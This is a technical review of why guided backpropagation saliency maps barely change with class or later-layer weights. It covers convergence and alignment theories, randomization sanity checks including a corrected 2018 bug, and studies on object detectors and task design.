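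Guided backpropagation passes on non-negative signals, but it then multiplies them by the network's actual weights, which can be positive or negative. The signal determines which of the resulting values it keeps, so its backward step is not multiplication by a fixed matrix. Sixt and colleagues also say that the step is non-linear and that the method fails for a different reason.

A small network shows that the difference is real. The image has four pixels, all equal to 1, and each layer has four ReLU units with the weights

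$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 1 & -3 \\ 2 & 2 & -3 & 1 \\ 1 & -3 & 2 & 2 \\ -3 & 1 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row adds up to 2, so all units are on in every layer. The logit for class 1 is the sum of the first two units in the last layer, and the logit for class 2 is the sum of the other two. For class 1, the guided signal starts as $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and becomes $(4, 4, -2, -2)$ one layer down. The next backward mask removes the negative values, leaving four times the starting signal, and this repeats at every layer. Class 2 behaves the same way with the pairs swapped.

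| Number of layers | Cosine between the two classes, $z^+$ rule | Cosine between the two classes, guided rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.77 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 0.97 | −0.80 |
| 8 | 0.999 | −0.80 |

The $z^+$ maps converge as the theorem requires, but the guided maps never do, so no theorem about depth alone can prove that guided backpropagation ignores the class. The result must depend on the properties of the weights.

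With random weights the guided signals do converge, only more slowly. Sixt and colleagues simulated matrix chains that include a ReLU, and a short calculation gives an idea of the speed. Let two signals with a cosine of $\rho = \cos\theta$ arrive at a wide layer whose weights are Gaussian and independent of the signals. Setting the negative entries of both signals to zero and multiplying by the weights changes the cosine to

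$$\rho' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

This is larger than $\rho$ unless $\rho$ is 1. For two unrelated classes, the cosine starts at 0 and reaches 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five, 0.87 after ten and 0.92 after fifteen, the number of ReLU layers in VGG-16. Under the same assumptions, the cosine for the ordinary gradient stays at 0 at any depth, because the ordinary gradient doesn't clip the signals.

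The convergence here comes entirely from the backward mask, so it applies to the deconvnet as well. That fits the tests by Nie and colleagues, where the deconvnet's maps hardly changed between logits. The calculation probably underestimates the effect for guided backpropagation because it ignores the dependence between the active weights and the image. This dependence pulls the signals for all classes towards the same target.

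### Random signals in real networks

A theorem about infinitely many matrices does not prove what happens in a network with 16 layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network for CIFAR-10, using 200 images. They used SSIM to compare saliency maps for the correct class with those for a random one.

They also introduced cosine similarity convergence, a measure that requires neither saliency maps nor altered weights. They replace the backward signal at a chosen layer with a random vector and run the rest of the backward pass as usual. Then they repeat this with a second random vector and calculate the cosine between the two signals at each lower layer. If the cosine approaches 1, the lower layers erase the differences between the two starting signals. Because the measure follows the signal through the network, it also shows where this happens, which a comparison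 of finished maps cannot show.

The cosine reached 0.99 or more with several of the modified rules. Of the methods examined, only DeepLIFT produced maps that still depended on the later layers. Guided backpropagation's maps did not, although the rank-1 theorem doesn't apply to that method.

At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the two signals are still 8 degrees apart. Gu and Tresp amplify this kind of difference by subtracting one map from another.

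### Alignment with each layer's input

Neither clipping nor rank-1 convergence explains why the common direction looks like the photograph. To explain this, Zheng and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP and related methods share a "negative filtering rule". Under this rule, the methods discard negative contributions, so they pass down a sum of the active units' weights, each multiplied by a non-negative coefficient.

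The isotropy theorem extends the averaging step of the one-layer proof from Gaussian weights to any distribution without a preferred direction. Rotating the weight vectors around the axis of the input $h$ changes neither their distribution nor which of them the forward mask keeps, so the average of the kept vectors has to lie along that axis.

To see what happens over several layers, split each unit's weight vector $w_i$ into a part along the layer's input and a remainder $e_i$ at right angles to it. Without biases, the length of the first part is fixed by the unit's forward input $z_i$, and the guided signal becomes

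$$R_{l-1} = \frac{u_l^\top z_l}{\|h_{l-1}\|^2}\, h_{l-1} \;+\; \sum_i u_{l,i}\, e_i .$$

This is true for any weights, trained or random. The first term is a copy of the layer's input scaled by a coefficient that is never negative, which restates the inner-product result. Whether this copy dominates depends on the second term. If the remainders $e_i$ are nearly at right angles to one another, the copy outgrows their sum as the number of units rises, as in the one-layer case. If the remainders share a direction, they reinforce each other, as the two large components did in the example where the cosine fell to 0.2.

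A backward signal that resembles one layer's activations gives the most weight to the units that responded most strongly. Those are the units whose weights best match the layer's input, so the signal one layer down resembles that layer's activations too. Zheng and colleagues call the repetition of this step through the network "cascade alignment" and derive it under orthogonality conditions.

For wide dense layers of equal size with random Gaussian weights, one can calculate how closely the backward signal aligns with the activations. If the starting signal is unrelated to the activations, the cosine is about 0.30 after one layer and 0.41 after two, and it levels off near 0.46. Alignment therefore persists through any number of layers but doesn't become perfect. In the first layer, it also depends on the number of units per pixel, and with ten units per pixel the cosine between the map and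 the image rises to about 0.85.

### Testing the alignment account

In one experiment on VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues tested their account with random weights drawn from Gaussian, ring-shaped and uniform distributions. A ring centred on zero has no preferred direction, so the theorem applies to it directly. Independent uniform weights fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners, so the average can point in a different direction from the input. In two dimensions, an input at 22.5 degrees would produce an average at about 16 degrees. The discrepancy shrinks when each unit has hundreds of inputs and none dominates its sum, so the account predicts a recognisable image for uniform weights too.

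They also compared removing weights with randomizing them. Both destroy what the network has learned, but they have different effects in the formula above. A unit with random weights still has a component along its input when it is on, so it still contributes to the copy, while a removed weight contributes nothing. If alignment is the cause, a map can persist after randomization even though the method is sensitive to the layer.

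A third comparison, between large and small activations, is relevant to a rival explanation. *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) proposes that strongly active units tend to keep contributing strongly when the layers above them become random. Alignment also gives these units a larger role. With Gaussian weights and equal signals, the more active half of the units that are on supplies about 80% of the copy of the input. But these units contribute more because their weights match the input, and many weakly active units together could still produce a faint copy.

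Zheng and colleagues conclude that alignment explains the known behavior of these methods and predicts phenomena that earlier theories did not cover. However, the theorem's main condition does not hold after training, because trained filters have preferred directions. The decomposition into a copy and a remainder still applies, but the remainder has structure that cannot be predicted from isotropy.

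Zheng and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from alignment than Nie and colleagues did. They regard the map as the key input information that the network uses, and they tested this by feeding a normalised map back into the network as an image. With a ResNet-18 on the ImageNet validation images, the map alone reproduced the original decision for some images, while for others the decision changed considerably. Decisions in the first group were more often correct.

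Deleting the pixels with below-average scores gave only a weak relation to correctness. Deleting those with small absolute scores worked better, because it kept pixels with strongly negative values, but not as well as using the map itself. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weaker results to artefacts that deletion introduces.

The next experiment used networks with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give the answer an attacker chose. All four kinds of attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the maps highlighted the trigger in each. The map was enough to reproduce the decision for BadNet and Dynamic but not for InputAware and WaNet, apparently because the latter two triggers work only in combination with the rest of the picture.

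The experiment shows that the maps preserve features the network can use. It is weaker evidence that they explain a decision, because a network trained on photographs should often recognise a filtered copy of one, whichever logit the map was computed for. Feeding in the map for a wrong class would be a useful control. If the network still predicted the original class, the information would have come from the image and not from the chosen logit.

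### Where the two accounts differ

Rank-1 convergence and alignment both lead one to expect maps that barely change with the class, but they differ on several other points:

| | Non-negative products | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What the signals approach | A direction fixed mainly by the early layers | The input of each layer |
| What is needed | Many layers without negative entries | Many units with varied weights |
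| Effect of more layers | Signals for different classes become more alike | Resemblance to the input persists but levels off |
| Trained weights | Covered | Covered only approximately |

Experiments on random networks support alignment over rank-1 convergence as the explanation for guided backpropagation. A network with a single convolutional layer already reproduces the image, so the effect does not need a long chain of matrices. Adding filters improves the reproduction, which alignment predicts but rank-1 convergence does not. For the $z^+$ rule, rank-1 convergence is the stronger explanation because it is proved for that rule without any assumption about the distribution of weights.

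In trained networks, Nie and colleagues observed that the maps lose background, so they are not simple copies of the input. The maps nevertheless remain insensitive to the class. Clipping negative signals can explain both, because it pushes the maps for different classes toward a common direction, which need not be that of the image. The four-pixel network shows that clipping does not always bring the classes together, so the claim about trained networks still rests on measurement.

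Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offer a third explanation that applies only to LRP. They prove limits on the size of the scores that do not depend on the size of the weights, and suggest that this is why LRP changes little when later layers are randomized. For the $z^+$ rule, the scores are never negative and add up to at most 1.

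A limit on size cannot fully explain the effect, because the maps $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both satisfy it but have no nonzero entry in common. The limit becomes very loose when the rule also counts negative contributions. If the extra positive and negative parts are treated equally ($\beta = 1$), the permitted range for a 16-layer network is about 3 billion. The result also does not carry over to guided backpropagation, because doubling the weights of one layer in a network without biases doubles guided backpropagation's values.

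### Does it take a very deep network?

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) objected to the rank-1 theorem in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, using a benchmark with known answers. The benchmark pairs computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Each of the 39,761 questions in its simpler part concerns exactly one object, so one can measure what share of a map's total value falls on that object, or how many of the map's highest-scoring pixels do.

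The $z^+$ rule did well, and guided backpropagation was also among the most accurate methods. Arras and her co-authors suggested that the convergence Sixt and colleagues described might become dominant only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network of the same type, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They made 1,000 sets of $z^+$ maps, each with one map for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer of the same kind, and one for a different question about the same scene. The maps for the correct and wrong answers, such as "sphere" and "cube", showed no visible difference. Changing the question moved the highlights to other objects, but most pixels still changed little.

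The network's design explains why a new question and a new answer have different effects. The network combines the question with the image features before the final layers, so a new question changes the activations of those layers and therefore the matrices of the backward pass. Training teaches the network to match the words of the question to features of the right object, which then receives more of the signal. A new answer changes only the starting signal, and the lower layers erase that change. The effect therefore doesn't require a very deep network, at least for the $z^+$ rule.

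The retest did not include guided backpropagation, but the same reasoning applies to its good ranking. Arras and colleagues always explained the answer the network had predicted, so a map could score highly by following the question, even if it contained no information about the answer. They also tried two versions of guided backpropagation, one that changed every ReLU and one that changed only those in the convolutional layers, along with ten ways of combining the colour channels, and reported the best result. The second version uses ordinary gradients in the dense layers, where the network computes its answer, so negative signals can pass through them.

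LRP has a similar combination, which uses the $z^+$ rule in the convolutional layers and a rule equivalent to the gradient times the input in the dense ones. Its maps change with the class, but Sixt and Landgraf argue that the improvement is limited because the convolutional part still produces a nearly fixed pattern at each location. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, changing the class affects the brightness of each cell in an 8-by-8 grid but not the fine detail inside it.

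## Randomization tests and what they found

If the later layers barely affect a guided map, destroying what they have learned should barely change it. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests of this idea in 2018. The weight randomization test replaces trained weights with random numbers, and the label randomization test trains a second network on shuffled labels. Both compare saliency maps of the same images before and after the change. A software bug affected the 2018 results for guided backpropagation, so the paper's strongest claim about the method, that its maps do not change at all, is wrong.

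### Randomizing weights and labels

The weight test has two forms. Cascading randomization replaces the output layer's weights with random values, then those of the layer below, and so on until the whole network is random. After each step, the researcher makes a new map and compares it with the map from the fully trained network. Independent randomization randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. This isolates the influence of a single layer, whereas in a cascade every layer above it is already random.

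Adebayo and colleagues drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its extremes cut off. A uniform distribution gave the same results. They used three main types of network:

| Network | Training data | Structure | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ImageNet photographs | 17 blocks, randomized block by block | 93.9% (top-5) |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | 2 convolutional and 2 dense layers | 99.2% (MNIST) |
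| Small dense network | MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | 3 dense layers | 98.7% (MNIST) |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The test replaced the filters, biases and batch normalisation variables in each Inception block.

For its label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. The paper then compared this network's maps of test images with those of a network trained on the true labels. It ran the test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not on ImageNet.

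They illustrate why this matters with CT scans that have randomly assigned diagnoses. If a scan's saliency map stays the same after a network has learned the random diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

### What the similarity measures miss

The tests need a number for how alike two maps are, and Adebayo and colleagues used four:

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
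|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of absolute values | The order of the pixels by size of score | Reversed signs |
| Rank correlation of signed values | The order from most negative to most positive | Resemblance that survives a change of sign |
| SSIM | Averages, contrast and pattern in small windows | Differences in faint areas |
| Histogram of gradients | The directions of edges in each cell of a grid | Exact positions within a cell |

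The two rank correlations can differ greatly. If four pixels have scores of (0, 1, 4, 10) before randomization and (0, −1, −4, 10) afterwards, the correlation is 1 for the absolute values and 0.2 for the signed ones.

SSIM has a less obvious weakness. For a window with averages $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)},$$

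where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. For maps scaled to between −1 and 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0036. Take two unrelated windows that both average zero. If their standard deviations are 0.5, the score is 0.007, but if they are 0.01, it is 0.95. Two maps that are nearly blank over most of the image can therefore have a high SSIM even if their bright pixels have nothing in common.

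Adebayo and colleagues calibrated the measures by comparing the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four average scores were within 0.002 of zero, which shows that the measures can distinguish gradient maps from noise. But noise has strong contrast everywhere, so this test does not show what score to expect from two unrelated maps that are both mostly blank.

### The weight test as published

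Randomizing the weights changed both the gradient map and the Grad-CAM map. But by SSIM alone, Grad-CAM would have looked as insensitive as guided backpropagation, because both scored near the top of the scale throughout the cascading randomization of Inception v3. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map to the size of the image, so most of the small windows that SSIM compares are nearly flat, which may explain its high scores.

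Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method averages the gradient over a series of images that run from a baseline, typically black, to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. In the maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the histogram of gradients all showed this resemblance to the original map, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

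Adebayo and colleagues attributed the bird's continued visibility to multiplication by the input. When they multiplied one image by two different random vectors, both products kept the image's structure. The effect is strongest for MNIST digits, whose background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero regardless of the gradient. Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the image, so its resemblance to the input needs a different explanation, such as alignment between weights and activations.

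The paper reported "no change regardless of model degradation" for guided backpropagation in the cascading randomization test, for every network and dataset. The maps also stayed almost the same when any single layer was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, behaved the same way.

### The bug and the corrected finding

Sixt and colleagues got different guided maps when they repeated the weight randomization test. They confirmed that a bug in the 2018 implementation had kept the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps from changing when the early layers were randomized.

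The original result was already open to doubt, because a guided map is a sum of copies of the first layer's filters and should change when those filters change.

The bug also casts doubt on one of the 2018 paper's most striking pictures, which shows a skeletal X-ray of a child with two guided maps. One map comes from an Inception v4 network trained to estimate age from such images, and the other comes from the same network with random weights. The two maps are nearly identical. The bug may be responsible, because randomizing the whole network also randomizes the early layers. Without the bug, the maps would probably both resemble the X-ray but differ in detail.

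Sixt and colleagues randomized the layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from the top down. The guided maps stayed identical when only the last dense layer of VGG-16 was random. For the modified backpropagation methods that failed the test, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the 2018 paper's claim. Three of its four researchers had worked on the earlier paper. They reran the cascade on VGG-16 and described guided maps as invariant to the weights of the higher layers, not to all weights. They found the same for the deconvnet and several versions of LRP.

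Neither rerun names a layer at which guided maps start to change, but the partly trained VGG-16 of Nie and colleagues supplies one. Loading trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the rest random gives the same network as a cascade that stops just above that layer. Together, these experiments give the following picture for VGG-16:

| Layers with random weights | Effect on the guided map |
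|---|---|
| Last dense layer | Practically none |
| All dense layers and the end of the fifth convolutional block | Very little |
| Everything above the early convolutional blocks | More of the background appears |
| Every layer | A visible change, though the map still resembles the image |

Although guided maps depend on a model's early filters, they can't be used to check the whole model. If an engineer accidentally loaded a classifier with an untrained output layer, its predictions would be useless, but its guided maps would look normal.

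Many later texts repeat the stronger claim. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) says the guided map stays similar throughout the randomization. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) says guided backpropagation fails both the weight and the label test. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits the 2018 paper with showing that deconvolution fails, although that paper did not test the method.

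### The label test

The claim that guided backpropagation fails both tests also overstates the original label results. The guided maps from a network trained on shuffled labels looked different from those of a properly trained network. Adebayo and colleagues objected that the shuffled-label maps still looked plausible. For an image of the digit 0, the shuffled-label map still had positive scores over most of the digit, so someone who saw only that map would have no obvious reason to suspect the network.

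Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially in this test, and Grad-CAM maps broke into more separate patches. Integrated gradients maps changed sign in many places but kept the shape of the digit, much as in the weight test.

For guided backpropagation, these results don't support the paper's general conclusion that some methods are independent of both the training data and the weights, because a map that changes with the labels depends on them. Whether the changed map looks wrong to a person is a separate question, and handwritten digits are a poor test of it. A network that memorises random labels for digits on a black background still has to tell the images apart by their strokes, so a map that highlights the strokes may be accurate for that network too.

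### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes abruptly, would fail both tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar its output for three photographs was to saliency maps from Inception v3. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar.

They also made saliency maps of an image after setting every pixel that was not on an edge to zero. For guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, these maps looked much like those of the complete image, so edges alone are enough to produce most of a guided map.

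"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" warns that viewers may mistake an edge map for an explanation, because an object's edges often lie where they expect the evidence for its class to be, so the map seems to confirm their expectation. But a saliency map's resemblance to an edge map does not by itself show that the method ignores the model, because a trained classifier may also rely on edges. Randomization tests are needed to distinguish the two cases.

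To explain where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$. It slides the filter across a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big).$$

With $a_{ij}$ for the forward mask at position $(i, j)$, the gradient away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}.$$

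The value at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a flat region, every ReLU receives the same input, so they are all on or all off, and every pixel away from the region's edge gets the same value. Near an edge, some ReLUs can be on while their neighbours are off, which changes the value.

A single row of pixels is enough to see this. The filter below has weights 2, 1 and −1 for the left, middle and right pixels. The row continues at the same brightness beyond both ends.

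| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Input to the ReLU | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ReLU on? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Map | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only the unit at the last dark pixel is off, and it changes the map at the three pixels its filter covers. The map is 2 everywhere else, for both dark and bright pixels. If preprocessing had made the dark pixels negative, their units would be off and the map would still be flat in the dark region, but at 0 instead of 2.

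The formula is for the ordinary gradient, but it also holds for guided backpropagation in this network. Each ReLU output enters the score with a weight of 1, so the signal arriving at every ReLU is positive, the backward mask removes nothing, and the two maps are identical. The analysis shows that convolution and ReLUs can produce edges without training, but it cannot explain why guided maps of deep networks show edges more clearly than gradient maps. Adebayo and colleagues suggested only tentatively that a similar principle might apply to stacked convolutional layers.

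It does agree with the result for a random layer with many filters, whose guided map also loses the differences in brightness between patches.

### Networks trained on other data

Researchers can remove what a network has learned about a task by randomizing its weights, or they can use a network trained for a different task. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues made maps of 190 Fashion-MNIST images with a network trained on Fashion-MNIST and compared them with maps of the same images from three other networks. Two of these, one trained on MNIST and one on photographs of birds and dogs, had the same architecture as the Fashion-MNIST network, with five convolutional and three dense layers. The third was a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

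| Training data of the other network | SSIM, gradient | SSIM, guided | Rank correlation, gradient | Rank correlation, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

In the gradient columns, SSIM is as high as 0.70 even though the maps have no rank correlation. An SSIM of about 0.8 for guided backpropagation is therefore weaker evidence of insensitivity than it seems.

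Guided backpropagation had a rank correlation of 0.51 for the MNIST network, the highest of the 15 methods Adebayo and colleagues compared. Their summary of the results for all methods, that the maps were visually similar but had essentially no correlation in ranking, is therefore inaccurate for guided backpropagation. The correlation fell to 0.08 for the network trained on birds and dogs, although the image and the architecture were the same. Both figures would be 1 if guided maps depended only on the image and the architecture, so the difference must come from the weights.

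Adebayo and colleagues also ran a milder version of the label test, in which they trained a network to separate birds from dogs after giving 10% of the training images the wrong label. For some of these images, they compared this network's map with one from a network that had learned the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, including the gradient, so this weakness was not specific to guided backpropagation. The high similarity may partly reflect how little one wrong label changes a network.

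Researchers also disagree about what a failed test means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task confounds the results, and they found that guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on simple tasks they designed. *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* questions the method of cascading randomization.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names its class. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the weight test on three detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They made maps for the class score and the box coordinates, using guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. They randomized the weights a quarter at a time, starting with the last layers.

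They measured SSIM on 15 images and also scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the fully randomized detector's map still looked like an edge detector's output or still highlighted only the object in question. A higher score means greater sensitivity to the weights:

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
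| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad did not change the scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that success depends more on the detector than on the saliency method, and that newer detectors such as EfficientDet-D0 are easier to explain.

The top row doesn't support this conclusion for guided backpropagation. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so its guided maps are ordinary gradient maps, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. Its high score is therefore another result for gradients. Only SSD and Faster R-CNN test the guided rule, and guided backpropagation scored lower on both.

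A checkerboard pattern complicates the low score for Faster R-CNN. The pattern appeared in the guided maps as the model's weights became random, and it moved across the image, but SSIM stayed high because one checkerboard looks much like another. With SSD, the guided maps from randomized weights had sharp edges, like the output of an edge detector, and highlighted things other than the detected person.

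The study's discussion and conclusion conflict on these results. According to the discussion, every method passes the weight test because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM all changed. According to the conclusion, however, the SSD maps are insensitive to the weights and Faster R-CNN fails. The test has no agreed threshold for how much a map must change, so the same maps can support either reading.

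Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the label test on sonar images of marine debris, using an SSD detector with a VGG-16 backbone. They trained one copy on the correct data and another on random class labels, with noise added to the bounding boxes. The guided maps differed in strength, and those from the properly trained detector had sharper features, which the researchers counted as a pass. Rescaling would hide the difference in strength but not the one in texture, so the guided maps depended on the labels, as they did with the handwritten digits.

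## Does the map reflect the model or the architecture?

The case against guided backpropagation as an explanation of a network's decisions has four steps:

1. If a map explains a decision, it must change when the weights that produced the decision change.
2. The weights of the later layers help to produce the decision.
3. Guided maps hardly change when random numbers replace those weights.
4. Guided maps therefore do not explain the decision.

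Randomizing the later layers leaves the trained weights of the early layers in place. Critics who infer from this test that the maps show only the architecture and the image therefore need separate evidence.

### Must the map change with the weights?

The gradient map of the linear score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. Adebayo and colleagues used this example to motivate their weight test, and Mucsányi and colleagues call the test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

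The requirement in step 1 is too strict if taken literally. The scores $x_1$ and $-x_1$ can lead to opposite decisions, but both depend only on the first pixel, so a map of absolute values correctly shows $(1, 0)$ for both. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, states the rationale more cautiously, saying that an explanation that survives randomization is probably generic. A better version of step 1 would require the map to change when the pixels' effects on the score change.

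The case against guided backpropagation still holds after this correction. Randomizing the later layers changes gradient maps a great deal, which means the pixels' local effects have changed, but the guided map stays almost the same. Anyone who defends the method by arguing that a saliency map need not describe local effects has to name some other property of the decision that the map describes, and show that randomization leaves that property intact.

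The further inference that the map reflects only the architecture and the image comes from a more tentative remark by Adebayo and colleagues. They pointed out that untrained convolutional networks represent images in useful ways. Such a network, when fitted to a single picture, can remove noise or fill in missing parts. A map that ignored the learned weights might therefore still reveal the assumptions built into the architecture, but it would be suitable only where knowing the architecture is enough.

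Showing that the architecture and the image account for the whole map would require changing the trained weights of every layer, including the earliest, and getting the same map. The 2018 paper seemed to do this, but only because of the software bug. Guided maps also differed between networks with the same architecture but different training data. Random networks show that convolution and the two masks are enough to make a map resemble the image, but other factors may also shape a trained network's map.

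### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a map should depend on the model, but argue that the usual images are a poor test of whether it does. An MNIST picture contains one digit on an empty background. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too, so the two maps can look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, because they often show a single centred object.

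They describe the task as a confounder, because it influences both the trained weights and the images. Their remedy is to average the effect of randomization over several tasks $t$,

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big),$$

where $S(x; M)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. "Confounder" is not quite the right word. In a randomization test, the researcher sets the weights directly and keeps the image fixed, so nothing confounds the comparison for that image. The difficulty is one of generalisation, since maps that stay the same on one task may change on another.

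Yona and Greenfeld built tasks on which a random network should respond to different things than a trained one:

| Images | What the network had to identify | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, about half of them with the bottom half deleted | Whether the digit was complete | Perfect |
| MNIST digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added | The added shape, or, for a second network, the digit | 99% |
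| Pairs of small photographs, one from each of two groups of five classes | The class of the photograph from the first group | About 77% |

In the last task, an espresso might appear next to an irrelevant baboon, and the correct answer is "espresso". Yona and Greenfeld made maps with a random ResNet18, one trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and one fine-tuned on the pairs. The first two networks' maps highlighted both photographs. The fine-tuned network's map highlighted only the espresso, with both guided backpropagation and the gradient. On the digit tasks, the guided maps of trained networks also differed clearly from those of random ones, and when there were several objects, the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant one.

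This is good evidence against the idea that only the architecture and the image matter, since both were the same for all three versions of ResNet18. It is much weaker evidence against step 3. A random network differs from a trained one in every layer, and fine-tuning can change every layer too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the later layers. Fine-tuning may have made the convolutional layers stop responding to baboons, and a guided map loses whatever those layers do not respond to, as it lost the background in VGG-16.

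The task also never required the maps to separate two classes, because the baboon was irrelevant to every class the network could predict. Khakzar and colleagues used PASCAL VOC photographs containing several objects, all from classes the network could predict, and the guided map hardly changed from one class to another. Together, the results suggest that guided backpropagation can separate an object relevant to the network's output from one irrelevant to all its classes, but has trouble separating two objects relevant to different classes.

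Chaszczewicz (2023) generalizes from Yona and Greenfeld in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* She argues that a failed randomization test shows that the network's built-in assumptions are strong enough to produce explanation-like pictures for that combination of method and task, not that the method is generally insensitive to the weights. This warning is fair for digits but less convincing for guided backpropagation's insensitivity to later layers and classes, which researchers have found in several architectures and in photographs with one object or many.

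Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the test may be too weak to be very useful. If guided backpropagation and the gradient both pass, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

### What top-down randomization leaves intact

Guided backpropagation does worse than gradients in top-down randomization but better in occlusion tests, which cover the pixels a map ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. In *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, Binder and colleagues raise a different objection, arguing that this conflict is largely due to the randomization test.

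Binder and colleagues prove that if two maps have fixed averages and non-negative covariance, their expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise. A method that ignored the model and drew new random numbers for every map would therefore get close to the best possible score. Gradient maps are noisy, so their low SSIM after randomization partly reflects noise. This is a good reason not to rank methods by SSIM, but it doesn't explain why guided maps stay the same. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has any effect.

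Their other arguments concern the partly randomized network, which has the form $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the remaining trained layers and $g$ the random ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so an accurate map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. In one experiment, they kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12, randomized the rest five times, and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Faces, a hat, the outline of a fish and a golf ball remained prominent each time, while a lake, skin and grass remained faint.

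They also show that strong activations tend to stay influential. Suppose a random unit receives $n_L$ strong activations and $n_S$ weak ones, and every strong one is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

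For groups of equal size, this is 15% when $K = 2$ and 6% when $K = 5$. If there are four times as many weak activations as strong ones, the figure for $K = 5$ rises to 12%. Regions that strongly activate the trained layers will therefore usually also contribute strongly to the output of the random layers.

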